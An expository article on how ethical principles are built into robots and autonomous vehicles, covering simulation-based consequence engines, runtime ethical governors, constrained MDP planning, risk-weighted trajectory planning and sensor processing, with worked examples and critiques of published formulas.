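If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the action least dangerous to the human, which here means moving ahead right and bumping into them. The human's safety strictly outranks the robot's, so the robot would also drive into the hole to reduce the human's danger from 4 to 3.

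The researchers tested the engine on e-pucks, small wheeled robots. One e-puck had the engine and another stood in for a human. The arena measured 2.2 by 1.8 metres and contained a virtual hole 60 centimetres square, which the "human" robot could not detect. A motion-tracking system supplied the robots' positions. The first robot's computer was too weak to run the simulator, so a laptop ran it and communicated with the robot over WiFi.

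The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, and the engine started a new check every half second. Each check therefore had about 300 seconds of simulated time, which the researchers used to simulate about 30 candidate actions for 10 seconds each. This was a long look ahead, but the environment was small and the "human" robot moved only 0.7 metres in 10 seconds.

When the robot with the engine was alone, it avoided the hole in every run. When the "human" robot headed for the hole, the robot with the engine left its route and intercepted it in every run. The near collision triggered the "human" robot's obstacle avoidance, which turned it away from the hole.

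The researchers then sent two "human" robots towards the hole from equal distances. The rescuer saved at least one of them in 19 of 33 runs (about 58 per cent), including 3 runs (9 per cent) in which it saved both. It saved neither in the other 14. In one of these failures, the engine favoured neither endangered robot, so the rescuer tried to reach both and arrived too late for either. Winfield and colleagues attribute the successes to noise. The robots never started in exactly the same place or at exactly the same moment, so the engine sometimes detected one danger first.

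They could have added a rule for choosing between the two, but left it out because they thought the choice should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds. That is a fair point about whom to save, but any rule, even a coin toss, would probably have saved one robot more often than hesitating did. The engine also kept no memory between checks, so nothing committed the robot to a rescue it had begun.

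The engine has also helped a robot protect itself. Robohub's *Simulation-based internal models for safer robots* reports an experiment in which a robot travelled down a corridor past other moving robots. The robot's average danger ratio, a measure of its exposure to danger, fell from about 20 per cent to zero when it used the engine. The journey took slightly longer, and the engine ran 8 to 10 simulations per time step.

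These results depend on how predictable the other agents are. The e-puck's engine modelled the "human" robot as continuing in a straight line, and frequent checks corrected the small errors. People are harder to predict because they also react to the robot. According to Robohub's *The pedestrian experiment*, when two robots with the same kind of engine approached each other, they sometimes kept sidestepping into each other's way, as two pedestrians do on a pavement.

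### Adding orders and self-preservation

*An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017) extended the idea to a robot that also takes orders. One of two NAO humanoid robots played the human and could give spoken commands. The other had a separate "ethical layer" that applied Asimov's three laws in order of priority: the robot must protect humans, obey them, and protect itself.

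The robot's controller guessed where the "human" was heading from the direction of its gaze. It then proposed at most five destinations, namely two fixed locations and three points along the human's predicted path. The ethical layer simulated each option and calculated how safe the human and the robot would end up:

safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

Here d is the final distance in metres from the dangerous location. Safety is about 0.08 at that location and 0.92 half a metre away.

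If the human's safety is 0.75 or lower, the option's score equals that number. If it is higher, the score is the robot's own safety, plus 0.75 for obeying an order or minus 0.75 for ignoring one. The layer overrides the robot's current destination when the best option scores at least 0.2 higher than the next best, which stops the robot from switching back and forth over tiny differences.

Vanderelst and Winfield ran four experiments and show five trials of each.

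| Situation | What the robot did |
|---|---|
| Its default goal is dangerous, and the human stands still | Went to the safe location |
| The same, but the human orders it to the dangerous location | Obeyed |
| The human walks towards danger | Intercepted the human, then went to its own goal |
| The same, but the human has ordered it to go elsewhere | Intercepted the human, then obeyed |

The robot behaved as the three laws require in all four experiments. In the third, it even went closer to the danger than the "human" did. But the conditions were easy. The "human" walked at about 3 centimetres a second, the rescuer moved at about 8, and the ethical layer ran about once a second. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres a second would cover about 1.4 metres between checks, and this robot could not catch up.

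### What a check costs

The work in a simulation-based check is roughly

candidate actions × simulated steps × agents

Suppose the e-puck's simulator advanced in steps of 0.1 seconds, the interval at which the robots carried out their actions. Simulating ten seconds would then take 100 steps. With 30 actions and two agents, one check would need 30 × 100 × 2 = 6,000 updates, or 12,000 a second at two checks a second. Adding a third robot would raise the number of updates per check to 9,000, and doubling the horizon would double it.

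In both sets of rescue experiments, a tracking system supplied positions to the robots, so they did not have to work these out from raw sensor data. The experiments therefore show that the check itself can take little computation, but not how much would be needed to extract the check's inputs from camera images.

The same is true of a more recent governor, which evaluates rules without simulation. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) presents nine rules for a care robot in a rehabilitation centre, each with a default and a list of exceptions. For example, at mealtimes the robot reminds a patient to eat by default. If the patient is asleep, it wakes them gently. If they are in REM sleep, it lets them sleep and informs a nurse. If the patient is also at risk of low blood sugar, it alerts the nurse.

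The governor gave the response required by the rules in all 750 randomly generated situations. The robot received its instruction an average of 76.1 milliseconds after the situation changed. Evaluating the rules took only 1.68 milliseconds of that, and the surrounding software and communication took the rest. The evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, but a set about the size of an existing 39-rule set for a car took only about 15 milliseconds. A test program supplied the conditions directly, so these times again exclude the time needed to recognise from sensor data that a patient is asleep.

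### Seeing only the next step

In *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (2021), Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein call ethical governors "myopic" because they consider only the system's immediate reaction at each time step. The paper cites Arkin's governor and the robots of Winfield and Vanderelst as examples. Its method builds an ethical principle into the planner, which reasons about the whole sequence of actions.

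Suppose the delivery vehicle's planner proposes turning into a narrow street beside a school. The turn endangers nobody, so the governor permits it. A minute later, children surround the vehicle, and it can only creep forward, reverse, or stop and block the street, none of which is good. A planner that had considered the whole route could have avoided the street.

Small risks can also add up. A governor that permits any crossing with a collision chance of 0.001 or less will permit 20 crossings in a row at that limit. The chance of at least one collision on the trip is then 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2 per cent, which might be far more than anyone would accept for delivering a parcel. *Mechanical Conscience* (Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues, 2026) argues that governors miss the slow accumulation of minor violations because they judge individual actions or short plans.

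The consequence engine looks 10 seconds ahead, so calling it "myopic" is a little unfair. Its limitation is that it simulates what follows from one choice of destination without comparing the choices the robot could make later. This is partly why the check takes little computation. If the engine did compare later choices, 30 options now and another 30 five seconds later would give it 900 sequences to simulate, and a third decision point would bring the total to 27,000.

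But a component outside the planner can still evaluate more than one action at a time. Lindner and colleagues designed their permissibility tests for finished plans, so a governor could apply them to a complete delivery route before the vehicle sets off. Batzorig and colleagues themselves say that "shields", external filters that can enforce rules about sequences of events, evaluate whole trajectories. Their own proposal is also a filter behind the planner. It changes each proposed action as little as necessary and keeps a running total of violations, which they call mechanical guilt. A governor that kept a running total of risk could stop the delivery vehicle from making all 20 crossings.

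A harder problem is that governors mostly depend on what the planner proposes. If a governor rejects a route, the planner has to find another, and it may propose many bad routes before a good one. Arkin's governor avoids some of this by searching for weapons and release positions itself, but then it is doing part of the planning. In the NAO experiments, the controller's proposals to the ethical layer included points along the human's path where the robot could intercept the human. A planner that ignored the human would have proposed such points only by chance. So a governor can block harmful actions from almost any planner, but to rescue people it needs a planner that proposes ways to rescue them.

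I therefore expect a governor to work well in the delivery vehicle for limits that apply at every moment, such as never entering an occupied crossing.

 It suits limits on the total risk of a trip less well, unless it sees the whole plan or keeps a record.

### A component that people can check

Vanderelst and Winfield defend a separate ethical layer on engineering grounds, though they acknowledge that humans probably don't have a separate module for ethics. The layer can act as a fail-safe just before the robot moves, and people can examine it without understanding the rest of the controller. Dennis and colleagues have applied formal verification to this kind of layer. Engineers can completely change the planner behind it, and can even put a rule checker over a learned policy that nobody can interpret. De Sanctis and colleagues can also replace the rules while the robot is running, without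 changing its planner.

A reader can find a fault in the NAO robot's scoring formula without running the robot, as with the bus-lane error. Keeping the human safe but ignoring an order scores at most 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. Obeying the order but leaving the human 33 centimetres from the danger scores 0.69, even though the formula treats any safety level up to 0.75 as harm. The robot would therefore obey, reversing the intended priority of safety over obedience. The same mistake would be much harder to find if it were spread across the rewards of a large planner.

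A governor that is separate from the planner can still be hard to inspect. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut, 2026) describes a governor that uses a language model to estimate the ethical risk of a robot arm's task from a written description. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the arm moves to a safe position. The threshold is easy to inspect, but the language model is not. In validation, the model classified about 73 per cent of descriptions correctly and missed 419 of the 1,285 unacceptable ones.

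A small component is also easy to tamper with. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) report three experiments in which they easily modified an ethical robot to behave competitively or aggressively. A robot can use the same predictions to lead someone into a hole as to keep them out of it. Changing "least danger to the human" to "most danger" in the e-puck's rule would be enough to reverse its behavior. They conclude that engineering alone cannot prevent such misuse and that governance backed by legislation is needed.

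## Building the principle into the search for a plan

A governor depends on the plans it receives. Designers can avoid this dependence by building the ethical principle into the search, so that the planner looks for the best plan among those that comply. Svegliato and colleagues, who criticised governors as myopic, designed such a method for MDPs.

### Keeping the task apart from the ethics

Their design has three parts:

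- The task model is an MDP that describes only the job, such as a map with travel times.
- The ethical context holds the information that the ethics needs, such as a list of forbidden states or a penalty for neglecting each duty.
- The moral principle ρ is a yes-or-no test of a whole policy.

The planner then solves one problem:

maximise V^π subject to ρ(π)

The planner finds the policy π with the highest value among the policies that satisfy the ethical principle. For the delivery vehicle, the streets and delays go into the task model and the collision chances go into the ethical context. The principle might be that the average collision chance at a crossing must not exceed 0.002. Engineers can change that limit without changing the task model.

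The planner can't test every policy, because even 20 states and 3 actions allow 3²⁰ policies, or about 3.5 billion. Svegliato and colleagues therefore describe a policy by how often it takes each action, which turns the search into a linear program, a type of problem that existing software can solve.

### A policy as a table of frequencies

The occupancy measure µ(s, a) is the expected number of times the system takes action a in state s, with later times counting for less. If the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the vehicle slows down at a crossing now and does so again two steps later, the measure for slowing down there is 1 + 0.9² = 1.81.

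The total reward of a policy is then a simple sum, and the planner has to

maximise Σₛ Σₐ µ(s, a) R(s, a)

subject to µ(s, a) ≥ 0 and, for every state s′,

Σₐ µ(s′, a) = d(s′) + γ Σₛ Σₐ T(s, a, s′) µ(s, a)

where d(s′) is the probability of starting in s′. The equation is bookkeeping. It makes the system act in a state exactly as often as it starts there or arrives there. Once the software has found the best table of frequencies, dividing µ(s, a) by the total for state s gives the probability of choosing action a in that state.

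The moral principle adds further lines to the program. Svegliato and colleagues give three examples, which they present as simplified versions of ethical theories.

| Theory | Principle | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Divine command theory | Never risk entering a forbidden state | T(s, a, f) µ(s, a) = 0 for every forbidden state f |
| Prima facie duties | Keep the expected total penalty for neglected duties within a tolerance τ | Σₛ Σₐ µ(s, a) × expected penalty ≤ τ |
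| Virtue ethics | Take only actions that a moral exemplar took in the same state | µ(s, a) = 0 for all other actions |

All three constraints are linear, so the software can handle them directly. Utilitarianism and Kantian ethics may need non-linear constraints, which require other solvers. (Kolker and colleagues plan with several moral theories at once.)

### Three calculations at the crossing

The vehicle at the crossing makes a single decision, so its occupancy measures are just the shares of encounters in which it keeps speed, slows down or stops. The linear program is

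minimise 4 × slow + 15 × stop

subject to keep + slow + stop = 1 and 0.01 × keep + 0.001 × slow ≤ limit

If the designers forbid any collision risk, the limit is 0, so the shares for keeping speed and slowing down must both be 0. The vehicle stops every time and loses 15 seconds.

With a limit of 0.002, the best solution is to keep speed in one encounter in nine and slow down in the other eight. The average risk is (0.01 + 8 × 0.001) / 9 = 0.002, and the average delay is 32/9, or about 3.6 seconds. Always slowing down would halve the risk and add only about 0.4 seconds to the average delay, but the program accepts risk up to the limit because the task model rewards only speed.

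The designers could instead use a score. The earlier score counted a collision as 10,000 seconds of delay, which made the vehicle slow down, but a different weight could change that choice.

| Weight of a collision | Action with the lowest cost |
|---|---|
| Below about 444 seconds | Keep speed |
| 444 to 11,000 seconds | Slow down |
| Above 11,000 seconds | Stop |

The switch at 444 comes from dividing the 4 seconds of delay by the 0.009 reduction in risk. The switch at 11,000 comes from dividing another 11 seconds by 0.001.

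These two methods are more closely related than they look. Relaxing the 0.002 limit slightly would save 444 seconds of delay per additional collision. A council that sets this limit therefore values preventing a collision at less than seven and a half minutes of delay, though it may believe it has avoided setting such a value. Any limit between 0.001 and 0.01 implies the same value, and any limit between 0 and 0.001 implies 11,000 seconds, or about three hours.

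### The price of morality

Obeying a principle can make the system worse at its task. Svegliato and colleagues measure this loss as the price of morality:

ψ = maxₛ | V^π*ρ(s) − V^π*(s) |

Here π\*ρ is the best policy that satisfies the principle, and π\* is the best policy without it. At the crossing, satisfying the principle adds 15 seconds when the limit is 0 and about 3.6 seconds when it is 0.002.

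The formula takes the largest loss over all states. In *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein considered the mean, median and sum, but chose the maximum because an average can hide a few badly affected states. For example, a principle might cause no loss on most streets but close the only road to a hospital.

Svegliato and colleagues calculated how much value a simulated car lost by following an ethical principle on three trips through a city. The speed limits were 25, 45 and 75 miles an hour, and the car could drive at the limit or 10 miles an hour above or below it. Each road had a 0.2 probability of heavy pedestrian traffic. The table gives the loss as a percentage of the value of the best policy without ethics, where value reflects travel time.

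| Principle | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid high speed | 14.6 | 15.3 | 20.1 |
| Also forbid normal speed in heavy pedestrian traffic | 21.1 | 22.4 | 27.9 |
| Duties, tolerance 3 | 16.1 | 16.5 | 24.3 |
| Duties, tolerance 6 | 12.0 | 11.8 | 21.4 |
| Duties, tolerance 9 | 7.9 | 7.2 | 18.9 |
| Imitate cautious drivers | 21.1 | 22.4 | 27.9 |
| Imitate cautious drivers who also avoid highways and crowded places | 40.9 | 94.4 | 30.3 |

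The car's second set of forbidden states and its cautious exemplars come from different ethical theories, but they slow the car by the same amount because both allow the same fastest behaviour. At least in this city, the choice of theory mattered less than the speeds the designers set under it.

The price should not rise in the last row, because under the paper's definition, adding exemplary journeys can only permit more actions. It probably rose because the simulation treated avoiding highways, the school and the college as an extra requirement on every trip.

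The table also doesn't show how many injuries the slower trips would prevent, so readers can't judge from it whether a 21 per cent loss is worthwhile.

### Comparing a constraint with adjusted rewards

The obvious alternative is to change the rewards until the system behaves well. Svegliato and colleagues asked seven planning and robotics experts, who knew MDPs but not ethics, to program the car using both methods in random order. The car was never allowed to drive at high speed in heavy pedestrian traffic. It could commit a lesser violation, such as driving at high speed in light traffic, at most once per trip on average.

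All the policies the experts produced with the constraint method met the requirements and were as fast as the requirements allowed. Most of the policies they produced by adjusting rewards either broke the limit or were slower than necessary. The experts needed an average of 24 minutes with the constraint method and 45 minutes when adjusting rewards.

Seven people is a small group, and the task suited the method because "at most once on average" is a limit on an expected total, which is what a designer enters under prima facie duties. The crossing example shows why rewards do badly with such limits. At a weight of 444 seconds, the vehicle's risk jumps from 0.01 to 0.001, and no weight reliably produces an average of 0.002. Some of the experts may likewise have been looking for a setting that didn't exist.

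### Randomised policies

Under the 0.002 limit, the delivery vehicle would choose at random at each crossing, as if rolling a nine-sided die. With a tolerance of 9, the simulated car also varied its choice, driving down the first road in light traffic at normal speed on some trips and at high speed on others. It varied its speed on only that road because a single limit on the expected total never requires the best policy to mix actions in more than one state.

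Rolling a die has some merit because, before the roll, everyone who might be standing behind a parked van faces the same risk of 0.002. A planner that doesn't randomize can meet the same overall limit by concentrating the risk in one place. If slowing down added 4 seconds to the trip on one street and 8 on another, it might never slow down on the second street, and the people who live there would bear the extra risk every day.

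But a randomised policy looks hard to justify at the crossing. The pedestrian in the ninth encounter faces ten times the risk that each of the other eight faces, and the vehicle gains an average of only 0.4 seconds per crossing. A lottery is easier to defend when people have equal claims to something they can't all have, as with the e-puck that could usually save only one of two robots. The delivery vehicle, however, could give every pedestrian the lower risk. After a collision, the company would also have to tell an investigator that the vehicle kept its speed because of a random number.

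Designers can remove the randomness by applying the limit to each encounter instead of the average, in which case the vehicle always slows down. Taking the most frequent action from the solution, which is how Nashed and colleagues define the policy, can exceed the limit. With a limit of 0.006, a vehicle following the solution keeps speed in five encounters out of nine, so one that took the most frequent action would always keep speed, at a risk of 0.01. To guarantee compliance without randomness, designers have to require a single action per state during the search, which makes the problem harder to solve.

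### What the model leaves out

These calculations include the pedestrian only as a chance of collision, so they don't count whether the vehicle frightens someone or makes them wait. Nashed and colleagues use the term "moral community" for everyone whose welfare counts in a decision, and point out that every ethical planner has one, even if its designers never wrote it down. A duty to stay in lane, for example, protects passengers and other drivers but may neglect cyclists.

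One of their principles explicitly accounts for the community of agents. It adapts the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, the idea that people should choose rules without knowing their own position. The designers hide certain facts about each agent's circumstances. Whenever a situation looks the same for the system and another agent with those facts hidden, the value of the system's policy must be within a tolerance τ of the other agent's value. This requires a model of the other agents' possible states and how good each state is for them. The computation needed to generate these constraints can grow exponentially with the size of the community.

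A constraint also can't make up for missing options. *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett, 2023) describes a power plant whose model contains only high and low prices, so customers pay the high price when a normal one would have been best. Similarly, if the delivery vehicle's designers had left out slowing down, the program would meet the 0.002 limit by having the vehicle keep its speed in one encounter in five and stop in the other four, which would raise the average delay from 3.6 seconds to 12.

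### Planning over continuous paths

A real car has far more than three options, because it can vary its steering and speed continuously. A linear program over a table of states and actions doesn't fit this problem well. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, use a planner that works through four steps:

1. It generates a sample of possible trajectories, which are paths with a speed at each point, and estimates the risk that each one creates for every road user.
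2. It sorts the trajectories into four levels of validity. A trajectory that exceeds the maximum acceptable risk can't be in the top level.
3. It calculates a cost for each trajectory in the highest level that isn't empty.
4. It carries out one time step of the cheapest trajectory and starts again.

The risk to a road user is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would cause. A neural network predicts the most likely paths of other road users and the spread of likely positions around them. The planner calculates the collision probability from the overlap between these positions and its own trajectory, and uses the highest risk at any moment as the risk for the whole trajectory.

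Harm runs from 0 to 1. Geisslinger and colleagues estimated it from US crash records as the probability of a serious injury. The main input is how abruptly the collision changes a person's speed:

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

Here m and v are the masses and speeds of the two road users A and B, and α is the angle between their directions. If a 1,500-kilogram car travelling at 10 metres a second hits a stationary 75-kilogram pedestrian, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 9.5 metres a second and the car's by only 0.5. The model also distinguishes people inside vehicles from people without protection. Unlike the Dutch goal function, it excludes the victim's age.

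### Combining the principles

The planner's risk cost combines four principles in a weighted sum:

J = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

- J_B, the Bayes principle, is the average risk to all road users.
- J_E, the equality principle, is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users.
- J_M, the maximin principle, depends on the greatest possible harm to anyone, however unlikely.
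- J_R, the responsibility principle, makes a person's risk count for less if that person created the danger.

In an example from Geisslinger's later dissertation, a car has to pass between a truck and a cyclist. The following risks are invented and leave out the truck driver, who is well protected.

| Path | Risk to car | Risk to cyclist | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer to the truck | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
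| Closer to the cyclist | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.0025 | 0.003 |

A selfish planner moves the car towards the cyclist, and so does a planner that minimises average risk. If average risk and equality have equal weights, moving towards the truck scores 0.005 and moving towards the cyclist scores 0.0055. The planner picks the lower score, so the car moves towards the truck.

Equality can also make the car take a pointless risk. Suppose the cyclist's risk is 0.002 on either of two paths, while the car's risk is 0.002 on the first and 0.001 on the second. With the same equal weights, the costs are 0.002 and 0.0025, so the planner chooses the first path, which is more dangerous for the car's passengers and no safer for the cyclist. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality.

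Geisslinger and colleagues want the responsibility term to reduce how much a reckless person's risk counts without ever giving the planner a reason to increase that risk. But their published formula divides the Bayes term by the number of road users and doesn't divide the responsibility term. With five road users, the risk to anyone with a responsibility above 0.2 would have a negative weight when the two terms are combined. The missing division is probably a mistake in the formula, but in a vehicle it could reward the planner for endangering a pedestrian who ran into the road.

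In *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised Geisslinger and colleagues' choice of principles. According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026), they objected that some principles had been taken out of context and that the principles can directly oppose each other. A weighted sum is meant to settle such conflicts, so opposition alone isn't a fault, but it makes the choice of weights decisive. Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights as an example and left society to choose the real ones. In a survey of 247 people reported in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024), respondents leaned towards minimising average risk but held a wide range of moral views.

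### Results and computing time

Geisslinger and colleagues compared the ethical planner with a selfish planner, which considered only the car's own risk, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. They ran all three in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios and compared the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. Both planners that considered risk produced lower risks for every group than the standard one. The ethical planner exposed the car to about as much risk as the selfish planner did, but put other people at much lower risk, especially pedestrians and cyclists.

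The planners' own risk model produced these figures, so they mainly show that the ethical planner reduces the estimated risk it was designed to reduce. The harm from simulated crashes is a more independent check, and the ethical and selfish planners caused similar harm to other road users. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this partly to the small number of crashes. In the simulations, other road users followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car, so the researchers left the responsibility principle out of the test.

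In the dissertation, Geisslinger measured the computing time on one core of a laptop processor.

| Task | Time |
|---|---|
| Ordinary planning | 1.1 ms per trajectory |
| Risk assessment | 1.3 ms per trajectory |
| Responsibility analysis | 0.3 ms per trajectory |
| Predicting five road users | 85 ms per cycle |
| Working out where they could legally go | 22 ms per cycle |

The ethical functions increased planning time by 145 per cent, but calculating the ethical cost accounted for only about 0.1 per cent of the increase. Most of the increase came from calculating collision probabilities, harm and the risk from fixed obstacles such as road boundaries. A planner designed to protect only its passengers would need much of that calculation too. With 100 trajectories, a full cycle would take about 377 milliseconds (270 + 107). The prototype was written in Python, a slow language for this purpose,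 and evaluated the trajectories one after another, so engineers could speed it up considerably.

Testing took much longer. The published code, TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*, takes around 48 hours to run all 2,000 scenarios in 10 parallel threads with a graphics processor, or about 14 minutes of thread time per scenario.

The planner looks only two seconds ahead. At 50 kilometres an hour, that is 28 metres, so the planner could not avoid the narrow street beside the school any better than a governor could. Putting the principle inside the planner helps with long-term consequences only if the planner looks far enough ahead. A vehicle would probably need one ethical planner for the route and another for the steering.

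### Later planners and road tests

The Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2023) announced that it would test the software on the road in its research vehicle EDGAR. Geisslinger's dissertation, accepted in April 2024, still listed this step as future work. The main successors from 2025 and 2026 have also been tested only in simulation.

In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) trained a policy by reinforcement learning and used the average, equality and maximin terms from the Munich planner as a cost that had to stay below a limit. They trained it on 1,300 recorded traffic scenarios and tested it on 75 others. With the strictest limit, the average risk to other road users was 0.071, compared with 0.158 when the same cost was a penalty in the reward and 0.398 with no ethical cost.

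This is weaker evidence for constraints than it looks, because two simpler versions with the same limit had risks of 0.165 and 0.213, no better than the penalty. One lacked a method for replaying rare dangerous moments during training, and the other lacked a memory of earlier observations. The results also varied widely between scenarios. The training method itself enforces the limit through a penalty, whose weight rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while it complies. Limits and penalty weights were linked in the same way at the crossing, but here the software searches for the weight. A learned policy may also fail to meet the limit, whereas a linear program guarantees compliance within its model.

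Tolksdorf and colleagues kept the explicit planner but changed whose perspective it uses to estimate risk. They point out that a car that overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in may be at little risk by its own estimate, while the other driver has good reason to be alarmed. Their planner therefore estimates each risk from both the car's perspective and the other road user's. It can minimise the car's estimate, the other road user's or the average of the two.

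They tested these options in 683 scenarios, most of them at T-junctions. The planner that used the average exposed the car to 7.5 to 8.7 per cent more risk than one that used only the car's perspective, but reduced the risk to others by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. Considering only the others gave the worst overall result because it endangered the car without consistently helping other people. The main weakness is that the researchers had to set other drivers' uncertainty about the car by hand. As in the Munich tests, the other road users did not react.

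### A constraint or a term in the score

Svegliato and colleagues give two reasons for keeping ethics out of the score. Small changes to a score can change behaviour unpredictably, and a score has to convert things like injuries and minutes into a common unit. The crossing illustrates the first problem. If a collision counts for 500 seconds, keeping speed has a penalty of 5 and slowing down has a penalty of 4.5, so the vehicle slows down. If the delivery department then doubles the value of time for urgent parcels, the penalty for slowing down rises to 8.5 and the vehicle keeps speed. This makes a collision ten times more likely, even though the weight given to collisions is the same. Doubling the value of time would not have altered a separate limit of 0.002 on the probability of a collision.

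The conversion argument is weaker, because the limit also implies a trade-off between risk and delay. Still, a limit lets people debate an acceptable level of risk, which they may find easier than deciding how many seconds of delay are as bad as a collision. But like a strict ranking, a strict limit can impose a large delay for a tiny reduction in risk, which a moderately weighted score avoids.

Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, would object to calling either method ethical reasoning. They argue that a machine only runs calculations and can't deliberate about values, so designers should aim for a minimally harmful machine. Their Ethical Valence Theory treats road users as having competing claims to safety and gives the car rules for settling them. Their objection is no reason to prefer constraints or scores, but it implies that the people who set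 the numbers are responsible for the result.

The best choice for the delivery vehicle is probably to set a limit on each encounter and use a score to choose among the actions that comply. Geisslinger and colleagues do roughly this, with the maximum acceptable risk as the limit. *Maximum acceptable risk as criterion for decision making* (2023) found that lowering that limit can reduce risk across the same number of simulated scenarios.

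### When no policy complies

Suppose a parked lorry hides so much of a crossing that even stopping carries a small risk, because another driver may hit the vehicle from behind. No policy can then satisfy a rule against any collision risk, so the linear program is infeasible. Svegliato and colleagues call such a system unrealizable and tell developers to reconsider the model or the ethical context. This is a useful warning if the planner computes its policy before the vehicle leaves. With a weighted score, developers would get no warning, because one action always ranks best.

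The warning is not reliable, though. The simulated car could always stay where it was, with a penalty of 120 seconds each time. A car that stays put enters no forbidden state and neglects no duty, so the program could satisfy either principle by never leaving home. The conflict between the task and the principle would then appear as a very high price of morality, and developers who check only whether a solution exists would miss it.

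A vehicle still has to act when no trajectory meets all its requirements. In that case, the Munich planner moves down to the next level of validity, drops comfort and travel time from the cost function, and minimises the risk cost alone until a valid trajectory is available again. Designers who use a strict constraint need a fallback like this. They also need to record each use of it, because a vehicle that often falls back is operating under a different principle from the one people approved.

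## Turning sensor data into the facts a principle needs

In most of the experiments described so far, a tracking system, test program or simulator supplied the planner or governor with its facts. A vehicle on a real street has to derive such facts from its own sensors, and critics are referring to this step when they call explicit planners inefficient on unstructured data.

### Millions of numbers, twenty objects

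*Quantitative Analysis of Storage Requirement for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) measured the sensor output of a research car with seven cameras and three lidars (scanners that measure distances with laser pulses).

| Source | Number | Megabytes per second, each |
|---|---|---|
| Camera, 1,920 × 1,200 pixels, 5 frames a second | 7 | 11.5 |
| Large lidar, 2.3 million points a second | 1 | 60.0 |
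| Small lidar, 600,000 points a second | 2 | 12.8 |
| Satellite positioning | 2 | 0.02 |
| Car's internal network (wheel speed, brakes and so on) | 1 | 0.2 |

The total is about 167 megabytes a second, or 14.4 terabytes over a full day. Newer vehicles probably produce much more, because five frames a second is slow for a camera. NVIDIA's guide *High Throughput Recording* gives a camera's raw output in bytes per second as width × height × 2 × frames per second. The driverless taxi company Waymo (2026) uses 17-megapixel cameras. By this formula, one of them would produce 340 megabytes a second at an assumed 10 frames a second, about twice the research car's total. Waymo (2024) listed 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars for the same generation of its system.

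Very little of the sensor data has to reach the planner. For *DrivIng*, Rößle, Xie and colleagues (2026) recorded an 18-kilometre route with six cameras, each taking 20 images a second of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. At three numbers per pixel, that is about 746 million numbers a second. Human annotators marked the objects around the car in ten frames for each second of recording, averaging 20.6 objects per frame by day and 12.8 at night. Nine numbers describe an object: three for its position, three for its size, and one each for its direction, class and identity. Describing the objects in the daytime scene therefore takes about 1,850 numbers a second, or one for every 400,000 from the cameras. At a crossing, the planner may need only one of these facts.

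The volume of raw data is also a poor guide to how much the planner has to reason about. Wang and colleagues found that the lidars' output didn't depend on the car's speed or the complexity of its surroundings, so the lidars produce as much data in an empty car park as at a school gate when children are leaving.

Some of the data is redundant too. Wang, He and Shi (2025), in *AVS*, thinned out lidar scans by keeping one point per 20-centimetre cube. The files shrank to 24 per cent of their original size, and a program that tracked the car's position from the scans was as accurate as before. Thinning took about 9 milliseconds per scan. One-metre cubes made the program fail, with an average error of 30 metres. A system looking for a distant child could probably tolerate less thinning than one tracking the car's position, because a small body produces few points even before thinning.

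Combining the sensors creates further problems. To work out how far away a pedestrian is, a vehicle may have to match a shape in a camera image with lidar points, which requires knowing the exact angle between the two devices. A one-degree error shifts the estimated position of a pedestrian 30 metres away by about half a metre, which can be the difference between the kerb and the road. De Araujo, Mounier and colleagues (2026) had to recalibrate these angles every time they reassembled their research rig, as they report in *Building A Multi-Sensor Platform For Autonomous Driving Research*. They also spent months tracing a fault in their satellite positioning to radio noise from the cameras' high-speed data connections.

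### Recognising a child

An engineer writing rules by hand to recognise a child would have to define a child in terms of brightness values. She might write a rule that accepts any upright shape about a metre tall with a round top. That rule would accept some litter bins and reject a child who is crouching, holding an umbrella or standing half behind a van. She could add a rule for each exception, but even for the same child, a cloud passing over the sun changes nearly every brightness value in the image. People recognise children easily but can't explain how they do it in enough detail for a program to follow.

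Object recognition moved in stages from hand-written programs to learned ones. In 2005, Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs published an influential pedestrian detector that counted the directions of edges in small patches of an image. They designed the counting by hand, but the program learned from example photographs which combinations of edges indicate a person. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a contest with 1,000 categories of object, using a neural network that learned its own visual features. The network's top five guesses missed the right answer about 15 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for the runner-up. Most research on object recognition soon used networks of this kind.

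Waymo, which runs a commercial service, uses machine-learned models to extract information from its sensors, and its vehicles have driven nearly 200 million miles autonomously. This is strong evidence that learned recognition can work on real streets, though total mileage doesn't measure how often a system fails to detect a particular kind of person.

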